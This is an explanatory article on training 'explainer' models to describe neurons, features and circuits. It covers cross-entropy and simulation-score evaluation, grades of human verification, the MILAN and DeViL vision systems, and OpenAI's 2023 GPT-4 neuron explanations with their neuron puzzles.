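# Training explainer models on human-verified descriptions of neurons, features and circuits

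## What is an explainer model, and when is a description human-verified?

An explainer model is a language model that learns to describe what a part of another neural network does. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks reach their outputs by examining their internal parts. Training sets the billions of numbers inside a large language model but doesn't label any of them, so for years researchers labelled the parts by hand, one at a time. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for every neuron in the older model GPT-2. GPT-4 worked from a prompt and had no special training for the task. Later groups trained a model on parts that already had descriptions so that it could describe parts that had none.

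The subject model, called the "target model" in some papers, is the network being described. How much to trust an explainer depends a good deal on who wrote the descriptions in its training set and whether and how anyone checked them. A description is human-verified if a person wrote or approved it after comparing it with evidence from the subject model.

### Neurons, features, heads and circuits

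A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at every layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, define a neuron as one of the intermediate dimensions in a layer's feed-forward block, the half of the layer that processes each token separately. Each neuron therefore has one activation per token. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, show a neuron in the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose activation rises on words from reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. The neuron's exemplars, the inputs that activate it most, include a request for a Python function that computes upper confidence bounds and a passage on the settings of an algorithm called Q-learning.

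Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the subject model's activations as a combination of a few active parts drawn from a very large set. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) writes this as two steps. The SAE turns an activation vector $h$ into $z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$, where few entries are active at once, and then reconstructs $h$ as $\hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is that feature's direction in the subject model's activations. On Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues such features, one from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B has the label "instances of the word 'description' or its variations", written by OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini.

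A layer also has attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one task. Kevin Wang and colleagues traced a much-studied circuit in GPT-2 Small in 2022. It completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 18 heads in six groups. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others turn the attention of later heads away from "John", and the "name mover" heads copy the remaining name. A role description is a sentence that states what one head, or one group of heads, does within the circuit.

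### What goes into an explainer

The older kind of input is text. Choi and colleagues run a large corpus through the subject model, keep the passages on which the neuron is most active, and put 10 to 20 of them into the explainer's prompt with delimiters around the high-activation tokens. Bills and colleagues had listed each token beside its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. Choi and colleagues found that this format produced worse descriptions, probably because the numbers break up the text. With either format, the explainer gets roughly the evidence a human annotator would have, and no information about the neuron beyond what the passages show.

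Other explainers receive the feature's vector. A direction is a list of numbers, and so are the explainer's own activations, which means that researchers can insert the one into the other. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, place the vector where the embedding of an ordinary word would go. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, write a prompt with a placeholder token at position $p$ and, after the explainer's second layer, add the feature's vector $v$ there, scaled to the size of the activation $h_p$ that the position already holds:

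$$h'_p = h_p + \frac{\lVert h_p \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}\, v$$

Meng and colleagues do much the same over a span of tokens and supply no example text, so explaining a new feature doesn't require searching a corpus. However, the explainer must be able to interpret directions from the subject model. To make this possible, all three groups either initialize the explainer from the subject model or a closely related one, or train a linear map between the two models.

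Neither format fits an attention head or a circuit very well. The evidence for these consists of experiments. Haklay and colleagues' system is an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with no training for the purpose. It receives attention patterns, projections of hidden states onto the vocabulary, and the results of interventions.

### The training loss

Fine-tuning means continuing the training of a finished language model on a smaller set of examples of one task. For an explainer, each example pairs an input $x$, either exemplars or a vector, with a reference description made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The basic loss is the cross-entropy on those tokens:

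$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

At each position, the explainer assigns a probability to the next token of the reference description, and training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to raise that probability. Meng and colleagues mask the prompt, so only the description's tokens contribute to the loss. Suppose the description is "city names", each word is one token, and the explainer gives "city" a probability of 0.5 and then "names" a probability of 0.25. The loss is $-\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.25 \approx 2.08$ and approaches zero as both probabilities approach 1.

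This formula doesn't depend on what the subject model does. The loss would train the explainer to write "city names" even if "towns and cities" were just as true of the feature. It trains the explainer to match a false reference as strongly as a true one, and to match the reference's wording as much as its content.

### The simulation score

Checking a description's accuracy requires testing it against the subject model. Bills and colleagues did this with a simulator, a language model that reads a description and a passage of text and predicts the activation on each token. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and near 0 when they have no linear relation.

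Take an invented feature that is active on city names, and a text of six tokens:

| | Flights | from | Tokyo | to | Paris | resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Predicted from "city names" | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Predicted from "words about travel" | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The real activations have a mean of 3, and their squared deviations from it sum to 110. For "city names", the squared deviations of the predictions and the products of the paired deviations each sum to 108, so the score is $108/\sqrt{110 \times 108} \approx 0.99$. For "words about travel", the corresponding sums are 30 and 18, so the score is $18/\sqrt{110 \times 30} \approx 0.31$. The broad description covers both cities, but it scores lower because it also predicts activity on "Flights", where there is none.

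The description "place names" is too broad, but on this sentence it yields the same predictions as "city names" and so also scores 0.99. Only a text that mentions another kind of place can reveal the difference. Suppose we add the three tokens "Norway exports cod", which have real activations of zero, and "place names" wrongly predicts 9 on "Norway". Its score over all nine tokens drops to 0.75, while "city names" stays at 0.99. So the score depends on the choice of text. Choi and colleagues mix five random passages with the 20 most activating ones to penalise broad descriptions, but random passages rarely contain the near misses that would catch a slightly broad one. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, makes the same complaint about a feature for the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't", where a simulator that marks every "stop" can still achieve a high correlation.

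Scores for different descriptions of the same real neuron can vary widely. For one neuron that responds to fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", Choi and colleagues sampled five machine-written descriptions. The one that listed the fragments scored 0.86, one about particular capital letters scored 0.28, and one about technical information and official documents scored 0.01. Feldhus and Kopf caution that the simulator used to produce all such scores is itself an opaque language model, and that a high score may partly reflect its own skill at matching patterns.

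### Grades of verification

Human-verified descriptions differ in how thoroughly they have been checked. The least checked are those a person wrote from exemplars alone, by reading the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and describing what they share. These inputs are a small sample of what a neuron does, and Choi and colleagues sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on weaker activations, which the exemplars leave out.

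The next grade is a description that someone has tested on held-out inputs, meaning text that wasn't used to write it. The human expert's descriptions in Choi et al. meet this standard. The expert could try a description on the simulator and revise it, and the team then scored the best version on a separate test set. Another test is to write new text that fits the description and measure how strongly it activates the feature. He et al. did this for a feature of Google's Gemma-2-9B that Neuronpedia had labeled as coding syntax and web development. A sentence about buttons in an HTML template, written to match that label, produced an activation of 0. Their own explainer's description named the Dart programming language and its core library, and a sentence written to match it produced an activation of 135.54, above the recorded maximum of 80.589.

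A stronger grade, at least for claims about cause, requires intervening on the component. In activation patching, researchers replace a component's output on one prompt with its output on another. If a head copies the remaining name, patching in its output from a prompt about Susan should push the model towards "Susan". For features, the usual intervention is steering. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) hold a feature at a high value while the subject model continues a prompt such as "I think". They then ask an LM judge (a language model acting as assessor) which of three sets of continuations matches the description, so a guess would be right one time in three.

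Bills and colleagues had a third scoring method, ablation scoring. In *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) call it the gold standard of the Bills paper. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions and measures how much the subject model's output shifts. The score is one minus the ratio of that shift to the shift caused by substituting the neuron's average activation. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, and Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation instead.

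In the last grade, the description is correct by construction, because a person decides what a component should do and then builds it. Atkinson and Feucht describe artificial text modules, each built around a key phrase such as "contains sarcasm", whose output rises as the input gets closer in meaning to the phrase. An automated method identified 88% of the phrases. Building whole networks with a known mechanism extends the idea to circuits.

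This ordering is rough, because tests on inputs and tests by intervention check different claims. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had gpt-4o-mini write descriptions either from exemplars or from the output tokens that a feature promotes. The exemplar-based descriptions generally did better on the input test and worse under steering, often by large margins.

Machine-written descriptions that only another machine has filtered belong to none of these grades. Meng and colleagues took their training descriptions from Neuronpedia and had a language model score each on how coherent the pattern was, how specific the wording was and how well the examples supported it. They kept the ones that passed, up to 48,000 per SAE, and they acknowledge that agreement with such references does not establish correctness. Li and colleagues call their Neuronpedia labels "gold", and He and colleagues use theirs as "ground-truth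 labels", but these terms describe the labels' role in an experiment. In one Neuronpedia entry for Llama-3.1-8B, for example, gpt-4o-mini wrote the label, a bot triggered the request, and the entry reads "No Scores". A filter can remove incoherent labels, but it misses errors when the writer and the judge misread the same examples in the same way.

A person could still make such a label human-verified by checking it against the evidence. A machine-written description can also be good without that check. No person checked the Dart description, but judging by the activations, it is much better than the label it replaced.

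### When a feature is active, and what it is part of

OpenAI's announcement of the 2023 neuron work gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a running count of sentences. The description "active on full stops" is accurate in both cases, so it doesn't show which function the neuron has.

A feature's effects on output provide some of the information that activity descriptions lack. Gur-Arieh and colleagues show a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. When they amplify it, the subject model produces words about war. Together, the two observations suggest that the feature relates to trade wars and bidding wars, which neither would have suggested alone. A role description must also specify which earlier components activate the feature, which later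 ones use its output, and for what task. Choi and colleagues state that their pipeline does not describe how the model reaches its decisions, and Feldhus and Kopf listed the automatic description of arbitrary circuits as an open problem in 2025. Even thousands of careful activity descriptions give an explainer no examples of role descriptions to learn from.

### Why train an explainer at all

In the work of Choi and colleagues, a human expert spent six hours on 100 neurons, or 3.6 minutes each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 458,752 such neurons, so describing them all at that pace would take about 27,500 hours, or nearly fourteen working years. SAEs add many more features to describe. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the largest open collection of SAEs at the time, for two of Google's Gemma 2 models, required tens of millions of explanations.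 Circuits take even longer. Haklay and colleagues point out that each one has typically taken several researchers a substantial amount of time.

One response is to do without reference descriptions, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Another is to train on verified descriptions. People have already spent hours on individual neurons and circuits, and the hope is that a model can learn from this limited number of finished cases how to describe new ones.

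## How is an explainer trained on descriptions that people wrote?

The fullest attempt to train an explainer on people's descriptions came from computer vision, a year before researchers used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) collected captions for about 20,000 neurons in networks that process or generate images. They trained a system called MILAN ("mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons") on these captions, and it could then describe neurons that no annotator had looked at.

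Earlier methods could only describe neurons using a fixed list of labels. Network Dissection (2017) used images in which people had labelled every pixel with the object, part or material it belonged to. It compared the region where a neuron was active with the region that each label covered, and gave the neuron the label with the greatest overlap. Compositional Explanations (2020) joined such labels with "and", "or" and "not". Such lists leave out many things that neurons respond to. Hernandez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active on patches of grass near animals, but not on grass without animals.

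### What the annotators saw and wrote

For each neuron, the team found the 15 images with the highest activation. A neuron in a convolutional network (the standard design for vision at the time) has a separate activation at each location in an image, so the team could see where in each image the neuron responded. They highlighted the regions where the activation exceeded the neuron's 99th percentile and masked the rest.

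Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then described each set of images. Workers were told to summarise everything inside the highlighted regions in one sentence, and that the regions might show one thing or several. Workers needed a good record on the site and had to pass a short test, in which they picked the best description for each of two neurons from another network. They earned eight cents per description, which took about 30 seconds to write.

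The resulting dataset, MILANNOTATIONS, covers seven networks. The classifiers AlexNet and ResNet152 and the image generator BigGAN each appear in two versions, one trained on ImageNet (photographs of objects) and one on Places365 (scenes). The seventh network is DINO, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet without labels. The dataset has three descriptions for each of 20,272 neurons, about 60,000 in total. At the stated rates, writing them took around 500 hours and cost a little under $5,000 in wages.

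These descriptions have the weakest grade of human verification because people wrote them from exemplars alone. Hernandez and colleagues call MILAN's descriptions partial and potentially noisy.

The annotators often disagreed, at least in their wording. Three people described one ResNet152 neuron as "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three may fairly describe the same 15 images, but they would lead a reader to expect different behaviour on other images. The captions for one AlexNet neuron were much closer: "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs".

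The team measured agreement between annotators with BERTScore, which uses a language model's internal representations to match each word in one text to the most similar word in the other, then averages the similarities. Identical texts score 1. The average between annotators ranged from 0.17 for ResNet152 to 0.27 for AlexNet, both trained on the Places365 scene dataset. These values are low, though BERTScore can't distinguish annotators who saw different things from those who described the same thing differently.

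### A captioning model and a phrase model

MILAN contains two small networks, both trained on the annotators' sentences. A captioning model estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would write description $d$ after seeing the exemplars $E$. A phrase model estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would write $d$ regardless of which neuron they were describing.

The captioning model adapts Show, Attend and Tell (2015), a system for captioning single images. A ResNet101 pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs converts each of the 15 images into a list of numbers, and the mask restricts that list to the highlighted region. The numbers come from several layers of the ResNet101 because a neuron might respond to a colour, an edge or a whole object. A recurrent network then writes the caption one word at a time, computing for each word how much weight to give each of the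 15 images. Only this caption-writing part is trained. Its main loss is the cross-entropy given earlier, with the annotators' sentences as the reference descriptions. The team held out a tenth of the training data and stopped training when the captions on that tenth no longer got closer to the annotators' wording.

The explainer's only evidence about a neuron is 15 pictures with masks. This makes MILAN easy to apply to a new network, because it needs only the images that activate each of the network's neurons most.

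The phrase model is a recurrent language model trained only on the text of the annotations, with no images as input. It learns which phrases annotators use often.

### Why MILAN penalises common phrases

People who describe hundreds of image sets reuse a few phrases, such as "objects" or "animals", that are safe because they are rarely false. A model trained only to imitate the annotators will give these phrases a high probability for almost any neuron, and will produce them whenever the images don't clearly support a more specific description. The neurons would then all get much the same description.

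MILAN therefore looks for the description with the highest pointwise mutual information with the exemplars:

$$\text{pmi}(d; E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

A description scores well if people are more likely to write it about these exemplar images than about neurons in general. By Bayes' rule, this score equals $\log p(E \mid d) - \log p(E)$. Since $p(E)$ is the same for every description, the highest-scoring description is the one that makes these images most probable. "Objects" fits thousands of image sets, so it makes no single set very probable.

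In practice, Hernandez and colleagues found that the full penalty produced broken English, because it also punishes common function words such as "the". They added a weight $\lambda$:

$$\text{wpmi}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is plain imitation, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the full mutual information. Suppose that a neuron responds to the coats of zebras and tigers, and that there are two candidate descriptions with these invented probabilities:

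| Description | $p(d \mid E)$ | $p(d)$ | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "objects" | 0.30 | 0.20 | −1.20 | −0.88 | 0.41 |
| "striped fur" | 0.10 | 0.005 | −2.30 | −1.24 | 3.00 |

An annotator who saw these images would be three times as likely to write "objects". However, "objects" is only 1.5 times as probable here as for the average neuron, while "striped fur" is 20 times as probable. At $\lambda = 1$ the specific phrase scores far higher. At $\lambda = 0.2$ the generic one still does. The scores are equal where

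$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 0.30 - \ln 0.10}{\ln 0.20 - \ln 0.005} = \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 40} \approx 0.30$$

MILAN uses $\lambda = 0.2$ in every experiment, so in this example it would output "objects". The correction at that setting is mild, because a phrase that is 40 times rarer than its rival can overtake it only if the captioning model assigns the rival a probability no more than about 2.1 times as high for the given images.

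A large $\lambda$, however, can favor garbled phrases. Such a phrase might have $p(d) = 10^{-9}$ and $p(d \mid E) = 10^{-7}$. Almost nobody would write it about any neuron, but it is 100 times as probable for this neuron as for neurons in general, so at $\lambda = 1$ it scores 4.61 and ranks above "striped fur". For this reason, MILAN uses the weighted score only to rank 50 captions to which the captioning model assigns high probability. A good description that isn't among the 50 cannot be chosen.

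The team held out one network at a time, trained on the other six, and compared the output with the annotators' descriptions of the held-out network. Even this mild correction raised BERTScore over plain captioning, from 0.34 to 0.38 for the ImageNet version of AlexNet and from 0.31 to 0.37 for the Places365 version. For the ImageNet and Places365 versions of ResNet152, scores rose from 0.27 to 0.35 and from 0.30 to 0.31, respectively. Network Dissection scored between 0.21 and 0.25 on the same four networks, and Compositional Explanations never exceeded 0.03, partly because its long formulas contain many words that no annotator used.

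But MILAN's descriptions are plainer than its training data. Over all the held-out tests, they average 2.7 words, against 4.5 for the annotators. They use about 1,000 distinct words, against the annotators' 4,600, with twice the share of adjectives. In one failure reported in the paper, a person described a BigGAN neuron as "sea life" and MILAN described it as "similar color patterns". The low $\lambda$ is a plausible cause. Searching for probable captions is another, since every added word lowers a caption's probability. Separate tests are needed to tell whether an explainer has picked up its writers' habits.

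### Transfer to new networks

An explainer is useful only if it works on neurons that nobody has described. Hernandez and colleagues ran 13 tests of whether MILAN does, and the table gives the BERTScore between its descriptions and the annotators' for each test.

| What is new in the test | Trained on | Tested on | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the neurons | 90% of AlexNet (ImageNet) | the other 10% | 0.39 |
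| | 90% of AlexNet (Places365) | the other 10% | 0.47 |
| | 90% of ResNet152 (ImageNet) | the other 10% | 0.35 |
| | 90% of ResNet152 (Places365) | the other 10% | 0.28 |
| | 90% of BigGAN (ImageNet) | the other 10% | 0.49 |
| | 90% of BigGAN (Places365) | the other 10% | 0.52 |
| Architecture | AlexNet | ResNet152 | 0.28 |
| | ResNet152 | AlexNet | 0.35 |
| | convolutional networks | vision transformer | 0.34 |
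| Image dataset | ImageNet networks | Places365 networks | 0.30 |
| | Places365 networks | ImageNet networks | 0.33 |
| Task | classifiers | BigGAN | 0.34 |
| | BigGAN | classifiers | 0.27 |

Scores average 0.42 on the six tests within a network and 0.32 on the seven transfers. BigGAN shows the drop most clearly. When MILAN is trained on about 3,400 or 4,500 neurons from a BigGAN, it scores 0.49 or 0.52 on the remaining neurons of the same network. When it is trained on over 10,000 classifier neurons, it scores 0.34 on BigGAN, so the extra descriptions didn't make up for having none from that kind of network. But MILAN did about as well on the vision transformer, the most unusual architecture in the set, as on AlexNet, so a new architecture doesn't seem to be a great obstacle in itself.

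Most of these scores are higher than the annotators' agreement with each other, which was 0.25 for AlexNet trained on ImageNet, for example. This doesn't show that MILAN describes neurons better than people do, because a short, typical phrase can be more similar to each of three people's sentences than those sentences are to one another. BERTScore also has a weakness in common with the training loss, because it rewards similarity to what the annotators wrote even if they were wrong.

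Some of MILAN's failures are easier to see in individual examples. For an AlexNet neuron that an annotator described as responding to "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects", MILAN generated "noodle dishes", apparently because it misclassified brass instruments as noodles. For a neuron that responds to the crowd at sports events, it generated "athletes", which describes the part of the picture outside the mask.

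Hernandez and colleagues regard the BERTScore tests as a sanity check and say that the real test is whether the descriptions help people do something. They trained a small classifier on images of ten kinds of object, with the correct class name printed in the corner of half the images. The classifier learned to rely on the printed names. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test images with a random name in the corner, compared with 69.9% on images without misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. Deleting 13 of these neurons raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points, while choosing from all neurons by the same procedure raised it by less than one point. The team used the misleading images to decide when to stop deleting, and the gain was 3.1 points when they did not.

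In another application, the researchers used MILAN to describe neurons in 12 networks trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces, and searched the descriptions for words such as "face", "nose" and "eyes". They then checked these machine-written descriptions by inspecting every matching neuron by hand. They counted 142 neurons selective for human faces, compared with 213 in the same architectures trained on ordinary ImageNet, so blurring the faces had reduced the number of such neurons but hadn't eliminated them. An explainer that is often vague can still be useful here, because it narrows thousands of neurons down to a few hundred that a person can inspect. However, the inspection would miss face neurons that MILAN had described in other words.

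### DeViL, a better writer trained on the same data

MILAN learned English entirely from its 60,000 short captions. *DeViL* (Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a pretrained language model with 125 million parameters. It keeps this model and a vision network fixed, and trains only a translator between them. The translator turns image features into ten vectors, which the language model processes as if they were the opening words of a text to continue.

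Dani and colleagues usually train DeViL on three million captioned images from the web because, they note, collecting descriptions neuron by neuron is expensive at scale. These captions describe whole images and were not written to describe neurons. For a direct comparison, the team also retrained DeViL and ClipCap, an existing captioning system of similar design, on MILANNOTATIONS and repeated the 13 tests with each.

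DeViL's average BERTScore was 0.382, ClipCap's was 0.381 and MILAN's was 0.362. DeViL was clearly ahead of ClipCap on measures that depend more on exact wording, such as CIDEr, which rewards sharing distinctive phrases with the human references. It scored 33.7 on CIDEr, against ClipCap's 25.1. DeViL's BERTScore was 0.384 when it used the same ResNet101 as MILAN, so better image features don't explain its lead over MILAN.

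Averaging the two groups of tests separately makes the results less encouraging. DeViL improves on MILAN by about 0.025 within a network and by about 0.016 on the transfers, where it reaches 0.33 and ClipCap does equally well. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar networks is still about 0.11. If MILAN's main weakness had been its small vocabulary or clumsy writing, a pretrained language model should have helped more. The scores seem to be limited by the descriptions, or by using agreement with them as the measure. We can't tell which from BERTScore, because the same annotators supplied both the training data and the test answers.

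### Testing the descriptions on the neurons

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) object in *CoSy* that this kind of scoring measures how well a description fits the top images, not the neuron's overall behaviour. CoSy instead uses a text-to-image model to generate pictures of whatever the description names, then runs the subject model on those pictures and on a control set of ordinary photographs. If the description is right, the generated pictures should activate the neuron more than the photographs do.

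The main measure, AUC, is the share of all possible pairs of a drawn image and a control image in which the drawn image has the higher activation. If the control images have activations of 1 and 3 and the drawn images have activations of 2 and 4, the drawn image is higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A useless description scores about 0.5. To check the method, Kopf and colleagues applied it to output neurons, whose correct descriptions are their class names. The correct names scored 0.98 or 0.99, and random names scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

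They then tested 50 neurons from a late layer of each of six networks. The two methods they compared with MILAN aren't trained on people's descriptions of neurons. CLIP-Dissect searches a list of common English words and dataset labels for the one that best fits a neuron's activations, using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. INVERT chooses among the class names of a labelled dataset.

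| Network (training images) | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (ImageNet) | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161 (Places365) | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50 (Places365) | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MILAN is close to chance on most of these. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MILAN because INVERT picks its labels by maximising AUC, which gives it an advantage on this measure. MILAN also produced phrases such as "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", which Kopf and colleagues concede a text-to-image model can hardly draw. They reply that an explanation should be understandable to people, and that a phrase nobody could illustrate is a poor one. That is fair for "nothing" and "similar patterns", but less so for "white areas",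 which might be a good description of a neuron.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports a check that needs no drawn images. The researchers used SigLIP, another model that matches images with text, to estimate how well each description fitted each photograph in the ImageNet validation set, then correlated these estimates with the neuron's real activations. This is the simulation score applied to pictures. MILAN came last of eight methods on a late layer of ResNet-50, with a correlation of 0.09 against 0.24 for the best. It also came last on a vision transformer, with 0.02 against 0.30, but that result deserves less weight because of how MILAN's input was made. MILAN needs a map of where in the image the neuron was active, and these transformer neurons have only one relevant activation per image, so the researchers had to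 fill the whole map with the same number. The ResNet-50 result doesn't have this problem. MILAN's descriptions have now predicted activations poorly, compared with labels from a well-chosen list, in two evaluations with different weaknesses.

Kopf and colleagues also object that MILAN is tied to its annotated dataset, which limits its use on other tasks, and that it requires training at all. Their own scores are weak evidence for the first objection. All six networks learned from ImageNet or Places365, the two collections behind MILANNOTATIONS, so unfamiliar subject matter can't explain the low scores. The drop in MILAN's transfer tests is better evidence. MILAN is also harder to adapt than CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, although their dependence on word lists and labelled images is arguably a similar restriction. Replacing a word list takes minutes, whereas extending MILAN to medical scans would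 mean recruiting people who can read them, paying for thousands of descriptions and retraining the captioning model.

### What replaced MILAN in vision

By 2025, the leading methods for vision neurons no longer trained on descriptions of neurons. Four of MILAN's creators, Schwettmann, Hernandez, Torralba and Andreas, helped build MAIA (2024), an agent that instead prompts a general-purpose model to look at exemplars, generate or edit images, and test its guesses on the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues used MAIA to describe 100 ResNet-50 neurons, at about 65 cents per neuron, and 100 neurons of a vision transformer, at $1.16 per neuron. Collecting three human captions per neuron for MILANNOTATIONS had cost 24 cents per neuron in wages.

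People still served as judges in this work. For the five best methods in their automatic comparison, which excluded MILAN, Oikarinen and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to mark which images contained the thing described. They sampled 90 images for each neuron, not just those with the top activations, and showed each image to two workers. Linear Explanations, which picks from a fixed set of concepts but fits the neuron's whole range of activations, came first with an average correlation of 0.19. CLIP-Dissect followed with 0.16. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which has a language model summarise captions of the top images, both scored about 0.12. The researchers suspect that these two did worse because they focus on the highest activations, which makes their descriptions too narrow. MILAN's annotators also worked only from the highest activations.

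*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) labels neurons with a loop that involves no training. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures is the concept's score. The language model receives the scores and proposes another concept, and this repeats ten times. For one neuron, the loop began with labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and arrived at "weightlifting". Averaged over six networks, LINE has an AUC of 0.95 on the CoSy test, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.82 for INVERT. LINE and CoSy use the same image generator, which inflates LINE's score. With a different generator, LINE's scores fall but stay above those of the other methods. In three quarters of cases, the winning label was an ImageNet class name that the loop had started from, so the ability to propose new concepts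 matters less often than one might expect.

CoSy found MILAN's descriptions too vague, but Zaigrajew and colleagues, who didn't test MILAN, say its descriptions are too specific to capture broad concepts. The short captions and small vocabulary that Hernandez and colleagues reported fit CoSy's finding better, although MILAN could also be wrongly specific, as with "noodle dishes".

Other recent work studies SAE features instead of neurons. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) give a vision-language model an empty image, switch on one feature in the part that processes images, and ask the model what it sees. The explanations improve as the language model gets larger, and combining this steering with the images that most activate the feature works best. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*,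 Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid labelling visual features because they consider it difficult and ambiguous. They train the connection between a vision network and a language model so that image content activates SAE features that already have labels from text. Another language model often writes the labels for text features, as on Neuronpedia.

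## Did the language-model explainers of 2024 to 2026 learn from human descriptions?

The language-model explainers of 2024 to 2026 mostly did not learn from human descriptions. Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, released one of the best-documented in October 2024 and trained it on descriptions written by GPT-4o-mini. People wrote the worked examples in the earliest prompts and the descriptions used to test the finished system. Both practices go back to the 2023 project in which Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe GPT-2's neurons.

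### How people and GPT-4 scored in 2023

That project used human explanations for comparison and did not fine-tune GPT-4 on them. In its credits, OpenAI thanks contractors who wrote and evaluated explanations, and mentions an earlier baseline for which researchers wrote their own. GPT-4's prompt contained a few solved examples and the evidence for one neuron. According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, that evidence was the five 64-token passages with the highest activations out of 60,000.

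OpenAI reported that GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the project's activation data, notes that both kinds of explanation had low simulation scores. GPT-4's explanations often named too general a category. The average score was 0.151. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation that scored 0.8 or more, and OpenAI found most of these neurons not very interesting.

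If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, no short sentence will predict its activations well, whoever writes it. Lee and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to such neurons and partly to GPT-4 missing roles that can be described simply.

Even the few high simulation scores overstate how accurate the explanations are. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts about a concept and on no others. It scored these claims with F1, which combines the share of matching texts that activate the neuron with the share of activating texts that match. An F1 of 1 means no errors of either kind. GPT-4's top-scoring explanations had a mean F1 of 0.56. The simulation score missed many of these errors because it penalizes overly broad descriptions too lightly.

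People can miss the same errors. Five of the researchers on Lee's paper rated explanations from 1 to 5 while looking at the neuron's activations on OpenAI's website, without knowing which prompt had produced each explanation. They covered 48 neurons, one per layer, all with an original score above 0.35. GPT-4's explanations from the original prompt averaged 4.37. On a larger sample of neurons chosen by the same rule, such explanations had an average simulation score of only 0.23. The simulator there was a version of GPT-3.5, which may have made poor predictions from good explanations. Still, a rater who looks mainly at strong activations can easily approve an explanation that fits them but predicts little about how the neuron behaves on other text.

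### The neuron puzzles

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a real neuron in advance, so Bills and colleagues also built "neuron puzzles", sets of text passages with made-up activations that follow a rule the researchers had already chosen. In an invented example, the activations might mark only the first number after every currency sign. The solver has to work out the rule. William Saunders had the idea, Henk Tillman built the puzzles, and a colleague, Rajan Troll, attempted them to provide a human baseline.

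Lee and colleagues gave the 19 puzzles to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and compared their answers with the official correct descriptions using an embedding model, which converts each sentence into a vector. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction. With the original prompt, the average similarity was 0.842 for GPT-3.5 and 0.856 for GPT-4. A simpler prompt, which showed the plain text followed by a list of the most activating tokens, raised these to 0.850 and 0.866. Lee and colleagues consider the gains from their prompts borderline statistically significant because there are so few puzzles.

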